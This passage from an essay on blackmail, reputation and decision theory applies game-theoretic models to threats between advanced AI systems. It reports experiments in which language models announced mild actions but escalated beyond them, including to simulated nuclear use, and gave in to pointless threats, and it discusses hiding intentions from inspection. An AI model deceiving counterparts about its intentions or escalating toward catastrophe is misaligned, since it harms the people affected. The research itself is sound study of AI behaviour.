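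This is reasonable evidence about which fear was stronger in these two cases, but it doesn't show that the weaker one was absent. The fears can also be hard to tell apart when the same powerful opponent will make most of the future demands. Myerson observes that adversaries may rationally prefer to fight now if they expect that accepting one line will bring a demand for another. If the threatener would make the next demand anyway, their fear is distrust. If it would make the demand only because it saw the target give way, their fear fits Kreps and Wilson's argument, with a single threatener who returns. A causal reasoner has grounds to refuse in either situation, but refusing prevents later threats only in the second.

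Myerson adds that reputations depend on an audience. A state has the most reason to keep its word when breaking it would damage its standing with everyone who matters, and this requires observers to state their judgements publicly. He thinks neutral observers do this best, since adversaries will not honestly say how reliable they think a state is. The same applies to a target that refuses a threat and needs others to recognise that it refused.

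### When the harm is too large to repay

The laboratory stakes were tiny. At Tingley and Walter's exchange rate, a defender lost 4.5 cents by fighting and could gain only 49 cents even if the fight kept out all seven later entrants.

The last round is still a small-scale test of what people do when refusing can't bring them any later benefit. In that round, 90 points was more than the defender could recover, and uncommitted defenders generally gave way. Many of them had fought until then, so their record of fighting was a poor guide to this choice. A target in the middle of a series is in the same position if the threatened loss is greater than everything it could still gain by refusing, although people might respond differently to losing a city than to losing a few cents.

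Kidnappings and ransomware attacks are common enough to study statistically, partly because most victims and governments survive them. Threats to destroy a state are too few, and their parties and weapons too different, for anyone to estimate in the same way how earlier refusals affect later threats.

In individual cases, reputation is only one of several possible explanations for resistance. In 1941, the United States restricted the oil exports that supplied about 80% of Japan's oil. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* recounts that Japan offered concessions in late August and early September, and that Washington first added conditions and then ended the talks. When Japan was again ready to comply in November, President Roosevelt made ten further demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and chose a war that they knew would be desperate. This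 reasoning did not depend on impressing later threateners. A target that expects ruin even if it concedes has little to lose by refusing, so in the earlier calculation, a small chance of survival was enough to justify refusing when w was 0.

In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States threatened to invade Cuba, but it also promised not to invade if the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, and secretly offered to remove its own missiles from Turkey. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, and the United States removed the ones in Turkey six months later. Robert Kennedy, who arranged the exchange, insisted on secrecy, and administration officials refused to acknowledge it for 25 years. During that time, anyone using the public record to test whether firmness pays would have attributed the Soviet withdrawal to firmness alone.

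## What can replace reputation where it fails

If nobody else will learn how the target responded, and the target will never face a similar threat again, refusing brings no later benefit, so an ordinary causal reasoner concedes. Philosophers disagree about whether conceding is the rational choice, but much less about what would have deterred the threatener. A causal reasoner can arrange some of those deterrents in advance.

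### One dollar to avoid ruin

Schwarz argues for paying a blackmailer in an example where refusing has no later benefit. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people's responses extremely well but not perfectly, so even someone who always refuses might receive the demand. You are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing is useless as a signal to future blackmailers.

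Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay the blackmailer. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because a person who refuses would probably not have been blackmailed. Schwarz considers this irrelevant because you have already been blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that refusing can look odd at this point. Their agent refuses even if it knows the blackmailer has misjudged it, because being the kind of agent that refuses is an advantage. They point out that a causal reasoner would pay beforehand for a binding commitment to refuse, because it would otherwise change its mind when the letter arrives. Their own agent wants to refuse both before and after the letter arrives, so it needs no commitment device.

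They also reject the complaint that such cases simply reward irrational people. A predictor who responds only to what someone will do, not to how they decide, treats everyone alike. The blackmailer would also leave a causal reasoner alone if she expected it to refuse.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, gives the causal decision theorist's usual reply that a disposition can be good to have even if the act it produces is irrational. On this view, Yudkowsky and Soares need to argue against the distinction between a good disposition and a rational act, not just point to the disposition's benefits.

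The post also quotes a harsher case by the philosopher Will MacAskill. You must take one of two boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. If she had predicted the left box, she would have put no bomb in it. She errs once in a trillion trillion times, and you are the last person in the universe. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, since people disposed to take it almost always find it empty and save $100.

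The predictor in this case gains nothing from your choice. If she instead collected the $100 and lost something whenever a person took a box with a bomb in it, she would be an extortionist who avoids people she expects to refuse. The person facing the bomb would then be a rare refuser whom she had wrongly expected to pay.

### Scoring the choice or the disposition

Both sides agree that a victim who has already received the demand does better by paying, and that a victim known to refuse receives fewer demands. They disagree about which of these comparisons determines what is rational. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

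Causal decision theory does better if the comparison starts when the threat arrives. A comparison over an agent's whole life must also include the kinds of situation the agent gets into. Schwarz describes the whole-life comparison as the one an engineer would make when choosing a decision rule for an agent. Its result still depends on the agent's surroundings. For example, an engineer would avoid functional decision theory in a world where someone punished agents for using it.

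Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such worlds by comparing theories only on "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on the agent's behavior in that problem. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, defends this restriction by arguing that the excluded cases should cancel out, because for every trickster who rewards causal reasoners for their theory, one can imagine another who rewards their rivals.

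Schwarz also objects with a case that does not involve a trickster. Suppose that having children would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. You believe that your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, so it recommends having them. A causal reasoner in your position would not have children and would have a better life. The example shows that functional decision theory's recommendations depend not only on which disposition would benefit you, but also on what the same theory would have led other people to do.

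*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks much of the dispute is about words and about which questions decision theory should answer. That seems right for blackmail. The first comparison is needed to predict what a causal reasoner will do in a single encounter, and the second to decide what sort of agent to be or build. The second has a definite answer once we know how often threateners would still approach an agent that refuses.

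### How well the threatener must know the target

Suppose that threateners always approach targets who pay. A target who always pays then loses the amount demanded every time, while a target who always refuses suffers the full harm, but only when threatened anyway. Refusing is better if the chance of being threatened anyway is lower than the amount demanded divided by the harm.

| Case | Loss from paying | Loss from refusing | Refusing is the better policy if refusers face a threat less often than |
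|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 2 | 3 | 2 times in 3 |
| Ransomware victim with files worth $3,000 | $300 | $3,000 | 1 time in 10 |
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 1 time in 1,000 |
| Schwarz's case, if ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 | $1 | $1,000,000 | 1 time in 1,000,000 |

In Schwarz's case, functional decision theory therefore recommends refusing only if the blackmailer wrongly approaches fewer than one refuser in a million, so "extremely reliable" has to mean at least that reliable. If the blackmailer misjudges one refuser in a thousand, both theories recommend paying the dollar.

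Reputation has the same weakness, because it gives a target a reason to resist a small demand backed by a huge harm only if the target has an almost endless future.

Threats can reach refusers for reasons other than a bad prediction. Ransomware that spreads by itself infects refusers as often as payers, so functional decision theory gives no reason to refuse if paying would recover the files. The same is true of a threatener who gains even when the target refuses.

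It is also hard to say when a prediction depends on the target's procedure. Under functional decision theory, an agent considers what would happen if its procedure had a different output. But a human blackmailer doesn't run an exact copy of her target's mind, and Bentham's Bulldog argues that there is then no fact about how her prediction would have differed. Bentham's Bulldog illustrates this with another example from MacAskill, in which two calculators behave identically except that the second puts a minus sign in front of a number whenever the first does not. Whether they run the same algorithm depends on what the minus sign means to the people who use them.

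A more pragmatic version of the theory avoids this question. The agent starts with the choice that causal decision theory recommends, then looks for ordinary evidence that someone else's behavior depends on how it decides, such as a simulation it can check or a predictor with a tested record. It departs from the causal choice only if another policy would do better even after allowing for the chance that the evidence is misleading. In the mechanical blackmail case, this agent refuses only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the blackmailer would have left a refuser alone, so it pays a stranger who is acting on a hunch.

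In the running example, deterring threateners takes a 50% chance of refusal. If only one target in ten refuses and threateners can't tell which, they threaten everyone. A target that refuses then gets −1, while one that concedes gets 0. Functional decision theory also recommends conceding in this case, because refusing would not have prevented the threat.

Suppose a threatener can examine a target and judge correctly, 80% of the time, whether it is a refuser. Because most targets are not refusers, one that looks like a refuser has only a 31% chance of being one, so the threatener goes ahead. Looking like a refuser protects a target only if the threatener's judgement is right more than 90% of the time, and the required accuracy rises as refusers become rarer.

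### A reputation for following a procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares's theory suggests that a target that refuses threats can have a reputation for being rational. It can become known for following a systematic procedure that accepts mutually beneficial trades but rejects threats that wouldn't have been made against a known refuser. In the reputation models, threateners instead suspect the target of enjoying a fight, being unable to give in, or misunderstanding its own interests, which can make it look as if the target profits from seeming irrational.

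The new description changes nothing within Kreps and Wilson's model, because a threatener compares b with the chance of a refusal, whatever the reason for it. The reason matters when the target faces a different kind of threat. If refusing would leave an ordinary target 30 worse off than conceding, a tough target that otherwise prefers refusing by a margin of 1 gives in, but a target known to follow the procedure might still refuse. Conceding to this large threat loses 2 and refusing loses 32, so refusing is the better policy as long as refusers face such a threat less than one time in 16.

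A record of refusing small threats gives little evidence of how a target will respond to large ones, so threateners would need other evidence of how the target decides. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* points out that people constantly reveal the rules they follow, sometimes by publishing long posts about them. For example, someone who publicly argues for paying blackmailers gives them useful information.

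### Borrowed protection

In the finite models, an ordinary target profits because threateners may mistake it for a true refuser, one that would refuse even in the last round. If everyone knew that every target was a causal reasoner with ordinary payoffs, Selten's induction would apply and every target would concede.

Functional decision theorists could be among the tough targets. In the earlier series of 20 rounds, where one target in ten is tough, suppose the tough targets have ordinary payoffs but follow functional decision theory. Threateners know how functional decision theorists and causal reasoners behave, but can't tell which kind a target is. A causal reasoner still expects a total of 34. A functional decision theorist that refuses every threat gets 2 in each of the first 17 rounds and loses an average of 0.75 in total over the last three, which leaves it with 33.25.

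The causal reasoners do slightly better because they can give in near the end. But if the functional decision theorists gave in then too, threateners would foresee it, no true refusers would remain, and both groups would get 0. Refusing in the last round is therefore sensible by functional decision theory's standard, even though each refuser loses by it. The causal reasoners get most of the benefit without taking the loss in that round.

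This does not make causal decision theory dependent on its rivals, for two reasons. True refusers can be causal reasoners who have unusual preferences or are unable to give in. And refusers need not exist, as long as threateners think they might. In Milgrom and Roberts's example, every threatener even knows that the target is ordinary, and the protection survives because this is not common knowledge. Still, somebody must think it possible that somebody else takes the idea of a refuser seriously, because an ordinary target would have nothing to imitate if it were common knowledge that there were no refusers.

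In an endlessly repeated game, deterrence can be an equilibrium even if no threatener believes the target might be someone who always refuses. Constant concession can also be an equilibrium, and ruling it out still requires that belief.

### Binmore against Gauthier

If repetition can explain why ordinary people resist threats, we may not need a theory of why refusing is rational in a single encounter. The economist Ken Binmore made this kind of objection to Gauthier's theory of cooperation. He holds that people cooperate and keep promises mainly because they will deal with each other again, as the folk theorem allows, and that a rational player in a truly single encounter does whatever is best in that encounter. Avoiding that conclusion requires assuming that people can commit themselves to a disposition and that others can see it, which Binmore regards as changing the game.

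Gauthier gives the example of a farmer who is about to retire to Florida. The farmer and a neighbour would both gain from harvesting together, but they can't rely on repetition to secure those gains because the farmer is leaving. Gauthier thinks a theory of rationality is wrong if it makes people unable to secure such gains. He extends the point to policies of resisting threats, though not to apocalyptic ones.

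Binmore better explains most of the behavior described so far, because governments, insurers and firms that refuse demands usually expect to face more. His argument doesn't help a target that faces only one threat, and isn't meant to, but it does show that such a target lacks a commitment the threatener can see. A causal reasoner is free to make that commitment if it has the means and acts early enough.

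### Binding oneself in advance

The most direct substitute for reputation is to remove the option of paying. Schwarz describes this kind of commitment, which some philosophers call "binding", as turning your future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without weighing the options again. A company might bind itself by placing its money under the control of trustees who have no power to pay a ransom.

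The threatener must be able to see that the target can't pay, and must see it before making its own commitment. In the running example, suppose it notices with probability v and otherwise makes the threat. Binding is then worth

2v − (1 − v) = 3v − 1

to the target, compared with 0 for staying free to concede. It pays if the threatener is more than one-third likely to notice. In the mechanical blackmail case, that figure rises to 99.9%. If the threat comes anyway, the target suffers the whole harm and can do nothing about it.

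The binding must also be hard to undo. Once a threat had arrived, a bound target in the running example would give up almost 1 unit to be released. If the threatener expects someone to sell the target that release, the binding will not deter the threat.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* claims that causal decision theory has no good general way to commit to future acts. This is true of an agent that can rely only on its own resolve. One commenter on the post observes that people are mostly in this position, since yesterday's plan to wash the dishes is only a recommendation today.

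DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that an agent with a real binding device can do better. Causal reasoners can commit to acts that will later be bad for them whenever the commitment improves how others treat them. In the comments on the post, a reader called interstice objects that an agent which keeps making such commitments has in effect adopted the rival theory. DiGiovanni replies that the two theories still differ wherever a commitment can't influence what others expect.

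Suppose a blackmailer studied the target last year, concluded that it would pay, and starts making threats tomorrow based on that study. A causal reasoner has no reason to commit today to refusing, because the blackmailer will not study it again. An agent that follows functional decision theory would still refuse, reasoning that the study would have had a different result for an agent that refuses.

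Binding is also dangerous when both sides can do it. DiGiovanni notes that each party wants to commit to its demand without first learning the other's, because a party that waits loses the chance to influence the bargain. If a target binds itself to refuse just as a threatener binds itself to punish refusal, the threatener carries out the punishment even though both acted sensibly on what they knew.

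### Handing over the decision

A target can instead give the decision to someone who would lose by conceding. One example is Schelling's insurance company, which has future claims to consider and so has a reason to resist even when the target expects no further encounters.

If the delegate has no such future, a contract can give it a different reason to refuse. Suppose a company hires a negotiator who must forfeit a large sum to the company if the company gives in to a threat. But once a threat arrives, both would gain by cancelling this clause and sharing what the company saves by conceding. Making the sum payable to a third party doesn't solve the problem, because the third party gets nothing if the negotiator refuses and so should accept a small payment to waive its claim.

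Besides seeing the contract, the threatener must therefore believe that the delegate alone decides and that the target can't take back control of the decision in time. A delegate who answers to many people with conflicting interests may be more convincing than one with a single employer.

If the threat comes anyway, the target bears the harm and has also paid the delegate. The delegate can also make the harm worse by serving its own interests. To protect its other business, an insurer may refuse a demand and leave a hospital without its records. The target could let the delegate refuse only when the harm is below some limit, but a threatener who knew the limit would threaten greater harm.

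### Wanting to refuse

Schwarz proposes changing what the agent cares about. If Donald, the man Stormy could safely blackmail, develops a strong sense of pride and would rather bring Stormy down with him than submit, refusing is the right choice under causal decision theory. Donald still decides for himself when the demand arrives, unlike a target who is bound to refuse or has handed over the decision, and his refusal doesn't depend on anyone else observing it.

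Schwarz uses vengefulness to answer an argument from evolution. Situations like blackmail have come up often in human history, so one might expect natural selection to have favored people who refuse. Schwarz replies that selection could have produced such people by giving causal reasoners a vengeful streak, without giving them a different theory of rational choice. Blackmailers have as much reason to avoid a vengeful causal reasoner as they do to avoid a functional decision theorist.

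Pride protects Donald only if Stormy knows about it before she acts. Because anyone can claim to be proud, convincing evidence has to be something an ordinary target would find hard to fake or too harmful to copy, such as visible anger or a refusal that Donald seemed to think nobody would discover.

The preference must also be strong enough. If the pride Donald takes in refusing is worth $10,000 to him, he will refuse a demand for $1,000 as long as the threatened harm is below $11,000. A blackmailer who knows this can threaten something worse. To refuse in Schwarz's one-dollar case, with ruin again valued at $1,000,000, Donald would have to value his pride at more than $999,999. He would then be safe from any blackmailer who understood this, but would still be ruined over a dollar if a blackmailer misjudged him and carried out the threat.

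When this happens, Donald has chosen well by his new preferences, but by the ones he had before he became proud, he has suffered the full harm for nothing, just as a bound target would. Pride can also do harm where nobody has made a threat, because a person who takes every hard bargain as an insult will turn down trades that would have left both sides better off.

To design a successful agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would choose a causal reasoner who cares what happens to others, rather than one moved by pride alone, because such an agent also cooperates in cases like the two people in separate rooms. But threateners can exploit that concern. An agent that would let its own secrets come out may still pay to protect someone else's, so a designer would have to decide whether the agent should also defy threats against other people.

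## Whether the protection reaches conflicts between advanced AI systems

An AI system that reasons causally can have the same reason to refuse a threat as a firm or a government, because it may expect more threats from rivals who know how it answered this one. In *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä (2020) considers a future in which several very capable AI systems compete, none can dominate the others, and no outside authority can enforce rules on all of them. Leskelä, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, compares their position to that of states, which find lasting peace difficult because they can't reliably commit to it.

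Leskelä mainly asks how advanced AI systems could make their promises and threats credible, and treats reputation as one method among several. Economists' models of reputation are about firms. An AI system differs from a firm because its developer can copy or retrain it, and its rivals may be able to read its workings. The effect of these differences on a reputation for refusing threats mostly has to be inferred from the economists' models.

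### Whether AI systems could commit to threats

Reputation matters most against committed threats, since a causal reasoner can often defy a threatener who is free to back down. Leskelä expects AI systems to find it easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion. The other side may have to do a lot of work to check that a complex system will do what it announces, and a trading partner has a reason to do this work but the target of a threat does not. Leskelä compares the extortionist to a kidnapper, who could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages.

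A target that declines to check must decide without knowing whether the threat is committed. In the running example, it loses 2 if it concedes. Refusing loses it 3 if the threat is committed and nothing if the threatener backs down. So even in a single encounter, a causal reasoner refuses if it thinks the probability that the threat is committed is below two-thirds.

Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic devices, such as the Soviet systems that were presumably built to launch a nuclear strike on sensor readings alone. Anyone can understand such a device without the owner's help. It is too crude for most trade agreements but well suited to a threat of destruction. It also endangers its owner. Leskelä notes that unforeseen details such as unusual weather have nearly caused mistaken launches. If this is right, the threats AI systems could most easily commit to would tend to be very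 destructive, and reputation protects a causal reasoner least against those.

### Rising stakes and fewer encounters

Leskelä doubts that a good record would prove much among systems that plan for the very long term. If the stakes rise over time, most agents would prefer to be honest while little is at stake, whatever they intend to do later. In a competition for expansion, higher stakes also mean fewer future encounters, because one side may be able to wipe out the others.

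The argument is about honesty, but it also applies to threats, because a target's record of refusing small threats is weak evidence of how it would respond to a large one.

Suppose that every payoff in Kreps and Wilson's model grows by the same proportion each round, and that a tough target would refuse at any scale. The threateners' equilibrium thresholds don't change, because each threatener still compares b with the chance of a refusal. With a 1 in 10 chance that the target is tough, the first 17 of 20 rounds still pass without a threat. But the last three rounds, in which an ordinary target gains nothing on average, now have the highest stakes.

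| Growth in stakes per round | Share of the total stakes in the 17 protected rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| 20% | 57% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 12.5% |

Rising stakes therefore leave the early protection intact but make it worth less. The prospect of elimination does more damage because it shortens the series. If the chance of another encounter falls from 90% to 50%, the largest loss that a concern for reputation can justify falls from 18 times the usual loss to 2 times. Rising stakes partly offset this because later threats are larger. If stakes also rise by 50% per round, the limit is 6 times the usual loss.

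A commenter on Leskelä's essay replied that if honesty at low stakes is weak evidence, fewer agents should bother to fake it, which would make it stronger evidence, until the two effects balance. Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium has a similar balance in its last rounds, where an ordinary target refuses only some of the time and each refusal raises its reputation.

The commenter's correction does not happen in the earlier rounds, however. It depends on agents losing interest in faking once faking stops impressing anyone, but fear of exposure can keep them faking. In those rounds, an ordinary target refuses every time, even though its refusals prove nothing, because a single concession would expose it as ordinary.

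The same commenter also objected that the meaning of a signal may be arbitrary when minds vary widely. Under some convention, constant lying about small matters could signal honesty about large ones. Kreps and Wilson ruled out the belief that a refusal is a sign of weakness, but that belief might be less odd among systems with very different designs and histories.

The commenter also suggested that early dealings could steer the participants towards a future in which many small interactions, instead of a few large ones, decide the important outcomes. This is Schelling's method of splitting a conflict into steps. A threatener with a large committed threat has no reason to agree to split the conflict, but systems that don't yet know who will threaten whom might. In the running example, a successful threat gains the threatener 0.5 and loses the target 2. A system would therefore want an arrangement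 that prevented such threats unless it expected to be the threatener more than four times in five, which the strongest system might well expect.

### One model and many copies

A developer can run thousands of copies of the same model at once. One copy may face a single threat and then shut down, while the model as a whole faces thousands. The reputation models don't specify whether the player is the individual copy or the AI model as a whole, and the answer depends on what threateners are unsure about.

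Suppose threateners think there is a 1 in 10 chance that training has made the model tough, in which case every copy is tough. If an ordinary copy would refuse a third of the time, one refusal raises the estimate to 1 in 4 for all the copies. Now suppose instead that toughness comes from each customer's instructions, and threateners already know that one customer in ten gives such instructions. A refusal then raises the estimate for that copy to 1 in 4 and leaves the others at 1 in 10. In either case, threateners must be able to tell which model or copy they are facing.

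How many threats a refusal can deter also depends on when the threats arrive. If 1,000 copies are threatened at the same moment, no copy's refusal can deter the threats against the other 999. If the threats come in ten waves of 100, a refusal in the first wave can deter at most the 900 threats in later waves.

When copies of a model share a reputation, one copy that gives in can also lose it for all of them, if threateners take any concession as proof that the target is ordinary. If each of 1,000 copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of conceding by accident, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Threateners who know about such accidents would presumably excuse a rare one and judge the model by how often its copies concede.

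Even if one copy's refusal protects the others, a causal reasoner may not count this as a gain. Suppose the copy that receives the threat will never face another, and its refusal would be worth 18 to the other copies. Refusing lowers its own payoff by 1, so it refuses only if it gives their payoffs at least one-eighteenth of the weight it gives its own. A copy that works for the same company as the others, or shares their goals, will easily meet this condition. A copy that serves only its own customer will not, so it gives in, like a hostage's family that pays a ransom even though refusing would help protect other families.

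An agent that follows functional decision theory doesn't need others to hear that it refused a threat, because it reasons that its other copies run the same procedure and will respond as it does. When a causal reasoner weighs the benefit of refusing, it counts only the threats that later threateners abandon after hearing about the refusal.

The developer has the clearest reason to care about the whole series. It resembles the chain store, with the copies as its branches, and it could train every copy to refuse threats or to give weight to what happens to the other copies. Its customers might object, since each would sometimes be harmed by a refusal that mainly benefits other customers.

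The threateners may be copies as well. If they share what they learn, they act like one threatener who keeps returning. If the target is unsure whether the threateners lose when it refuses, the two sides may fight a war of attrition. A thousand copies can spread the losses of such a fight among themselves, which a lone threatener can't do.

### How retraining breaks the record

Threateners can use a refusal to predict future behavior only if the system they meet later resembles the one that refused. Developers often replace their models, and the new versions can behave quite differently.

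Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 language models from seven developers each play 38 games, and measured how often they cooperated in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's four larger models, from two successive versions, all fell between 69.0% and 71.5%.

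Some of the change at OpenAI may reflect model size, because the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. The figures also measure only cooperation, and a model's willingness to refuse threats might be more or less stable. Still, a threatener who had studied GPT-4o Mini would have learned very little about GPT-5 Nano, while the record of one of Anthropic's larger models would have been a fair guide to the next.

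In the running example, suppose there is a 10% chance each round that the developer retrains the model, which makes the model's record worthless. The largest loss that reputation can justify then falls from 18 to 8.5, the same drop that gradual forgetting caused.

After an AI system gives in to a threat, retraining can make threateners unsure again whether it will give in next time, as a change of managers can at a company. If threateners expect the developer to respond to a damaging concession by training the next version to refuse, the concession may even make them more cautious, and the developer's reputation then matters more than the model's.

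### When rivals can look inside

A reputation exists because threateners can't see what kind of target they face. Early writers on AI safety often assumed that advanced systems would be able to read each other's source code. Leskelä thinks modern methods make this less likely, since they produce large networks that may be as opaque to each other as human brains. Researchers can't fully explain the behavior of a nematode worm with 302 neurons, despite years of work on a map of the connections between those neurons.

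Leskelä also describes ways this could change. Very capable systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read if being trusted were valuable enough. They might jointly build a much more capable system to judge whether each of them intends to keep its promises, though running it could use up most of what they gained. They might also rely on chains of trust, in which two systems that can't read each other both deal with a third that can read them.

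Some commenters were more optimistic. One pointed out that two networks could exchange copies and test them in invented scenarios that offered a chance to betray. Another thought it might be easier to examine a network than to hide intentions in one. That commenter had once worried that a system could pass inspection and then change itself, but now thought it would be enough for the system to commit to using the inspected network for a particular decision.

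None of these writers considers how inspection would affect a reputation for refusing threats, but the models suggest that it could destroy one. If it becomes common knowledge that the target is an ordinary causal reasoner, and everyone knows how many rounds remain, Selten's induction applies and the target concedes every time. If inspection instead shows that the target would refuse every threat, no one threatens it even in the first round, so it doesn't need a record of refusals.

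Less accurate inspection does less harm, and it works like the public news in Dilmé and Kolb's model. They measure how informative the news is by its Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here, that is the average amount by which one piece of evidence lowers the log-odds that a target is tough when the target is actually ordinary.

Suppose the evidence follows a bell curve, and its accuracy is how often an observer with no prior opinion could guess the type correctly from one piece. With the running example's payoffs, Dilmé and Kolb's conditions imply that a sufficiently patient target still deters every early threat in a long series if the accuracy is below about 68%. If it is above about 87%, a target with a weak enough initial reputation receives a threat in the first round, however patient it is. Their general conditions don't determine what happens in between.

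These figures assume that the pieces of evidence are independent. Rivals who repeat the same test on the same network may repeat the same mistake, in which case they learn more slowly and the target's reputation lasts longer.

Whether an inspection's result becomes common knowledge also matters, as Milgrom and Roberts's example showed. A target with a reputation to protect should therefore prefer private inspections to a published report. A causal reasoner that expects a thorough public inspection has a reason to turn itself into a true refuser beforehand, as long as its rivals would check before committing to a threat.

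Reputation would then matter most while it remains hard to tell what a system would do. Leskelä suggests that early AI systems might be poor at making commitments, though very capable in other ways, and their successors might become much better at it after redesigning themselves. A causal reasoner could rely on its rivals' doubt about its type in the early period, but later they might be able to see what it would do.

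### Language models in repeated games

Experiments show how some language models respond to a long series of rounds, a known last round and rising stakes. Affonso's prompts included the number of rounds, usually ten, and the full history of play. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, backward induction implies that players never cooperate. The table gives three models' cooperation rates across the study's cooperation games.

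| Model | First round | Last round | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% | 93% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% | 78% | 3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 3% | Below 3% | 2% | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Affonso compares this with a reputation equilibrium, in which a player cooperates only to keep its opponent cooperating. This fits the model's written reasoning, which referred to trust and reputation until the last round and then to strategy and defection.

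Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round because it valued cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not have applied backward induction. The fall in its cooperation rate to 57% may not have been a response to the approaching end. The larger models played against fixed strategies, some of which always defect, and Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always copied its opponent's last move. At the rates in the table, it would cooperate 57% of the time in any round if about 60% of its opponents had cooperated in the previous one.

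So one of these models behaved like an ordinary type near the end of a series, and another behaved somewhat like a type that keeps to its policy. A rival who couldn't tell them apart would have the kind of doubt that Kreps and Wilson's model requires. The evidence for individual models is weak, however, because each of the larger ones played each game only once against each fixed strategy.

How to interpret such results depends on whether the models know which round is the last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found cooperation rates between 0.89 and 0.95 through round 15 of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players could also send messages. An earlier version of the paper described this as a departure from backward induction. The revised version drops that interpretation because nobody had told the models when the game would end, and cooperation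 can be an equilibrium when the end is unknown.

Letting agents talk about each other doesn't solve the problem of a known last round. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of gossip among self-interested language-model agents, proves that when players know which round of a repeated donation game is the last, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for nobody ever to give. Like Selten's proof, this one assumes that the players' payoffs are known. Gossip can spread an agent's reputation only if others are unsure of something about the agent, such as its payoffs.

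### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in a setting much closer to extortion. The models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and Payne scored them on a scale that the models didn't see, where full nuclear war scored 1,000.

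Claude's conduct matched Leskelä's warning against treating honesty about small steps as evidence about large ones. When its actions were mild, they matched its announcements 84% of the time. It went further than it had announced 70% of the time in the middle of the scale and 60% at the top. Its opponents could see this record but did not adapt to it, and they seem to have made the inference Leskelä warns against.

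GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. Its median peak escalation was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear attack on the 19th, just after Gemini had cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through.

GPT-5.2 conceded early and fought near the end, whereas an ordinary target in Kreps and Wilson's model refuses early and gives in near the end. In both cases, a known end makes earlier behavior a poor guide to later behavior, but a threatener who expected every opponent to soften in the last rounds would have been badly wrong about GPT-5.2. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change.

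Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that the models may treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. Some of the models' reasoning supports the second explanation. In a game against another copy of itself, Claude wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve." The game had no other players to act on what they saw, although some scenarios included a warning that a state would lose its allies if it retreated. The scoring may also have mattered, since every game had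 a winner and a model could not win by surrendering.

A reputation for following through deters a threatener only if the threatener would rather withdraw than fight. If models really refuse every demand, a threatener who knows this should leave them alone, but in Payne's games the threats continued, perhaps because the models on both sides hoped to win by escalating. Two copies of Claude found each other highly credible, yet their game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, but they had a record of restraint and played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon.

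### Giving in to pointless threats

Payne's models would not concede, but some models in other tests have conceded too readily. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a person or business and a language model decides whether to give in. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in, while others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as frequently as to real ones.

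The researchers guess that pointless threats are rare in the text that models learn from. If someone in a story threatens to bake nine very salty loaves unless they receive $100, they probably have reason to think the other person minds. The team changed its prompts to correct both tendencies, so its main results don't show how often models would give in without those changes. It also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in 2024, and newer models may do better.

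Refusing now and then can't protect a target if a threat to do something trivial works on it as well as a threat to do serious harm. The threatener can choose a threat that it would lose almost nothing by carrying out if the target refused, so it has little reason to care about the target's record.

None of these experiments has a single target face a series of threateners who can see how it responded to earlier threats. Tingley and Walter's game with human volunteers had this structure, and researchers could run it on language models with few changes. They could then vary the number of threateners, tell some models which threatener is last, and raise the stakes partway through.

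### Deflecting threats instead of refusing them

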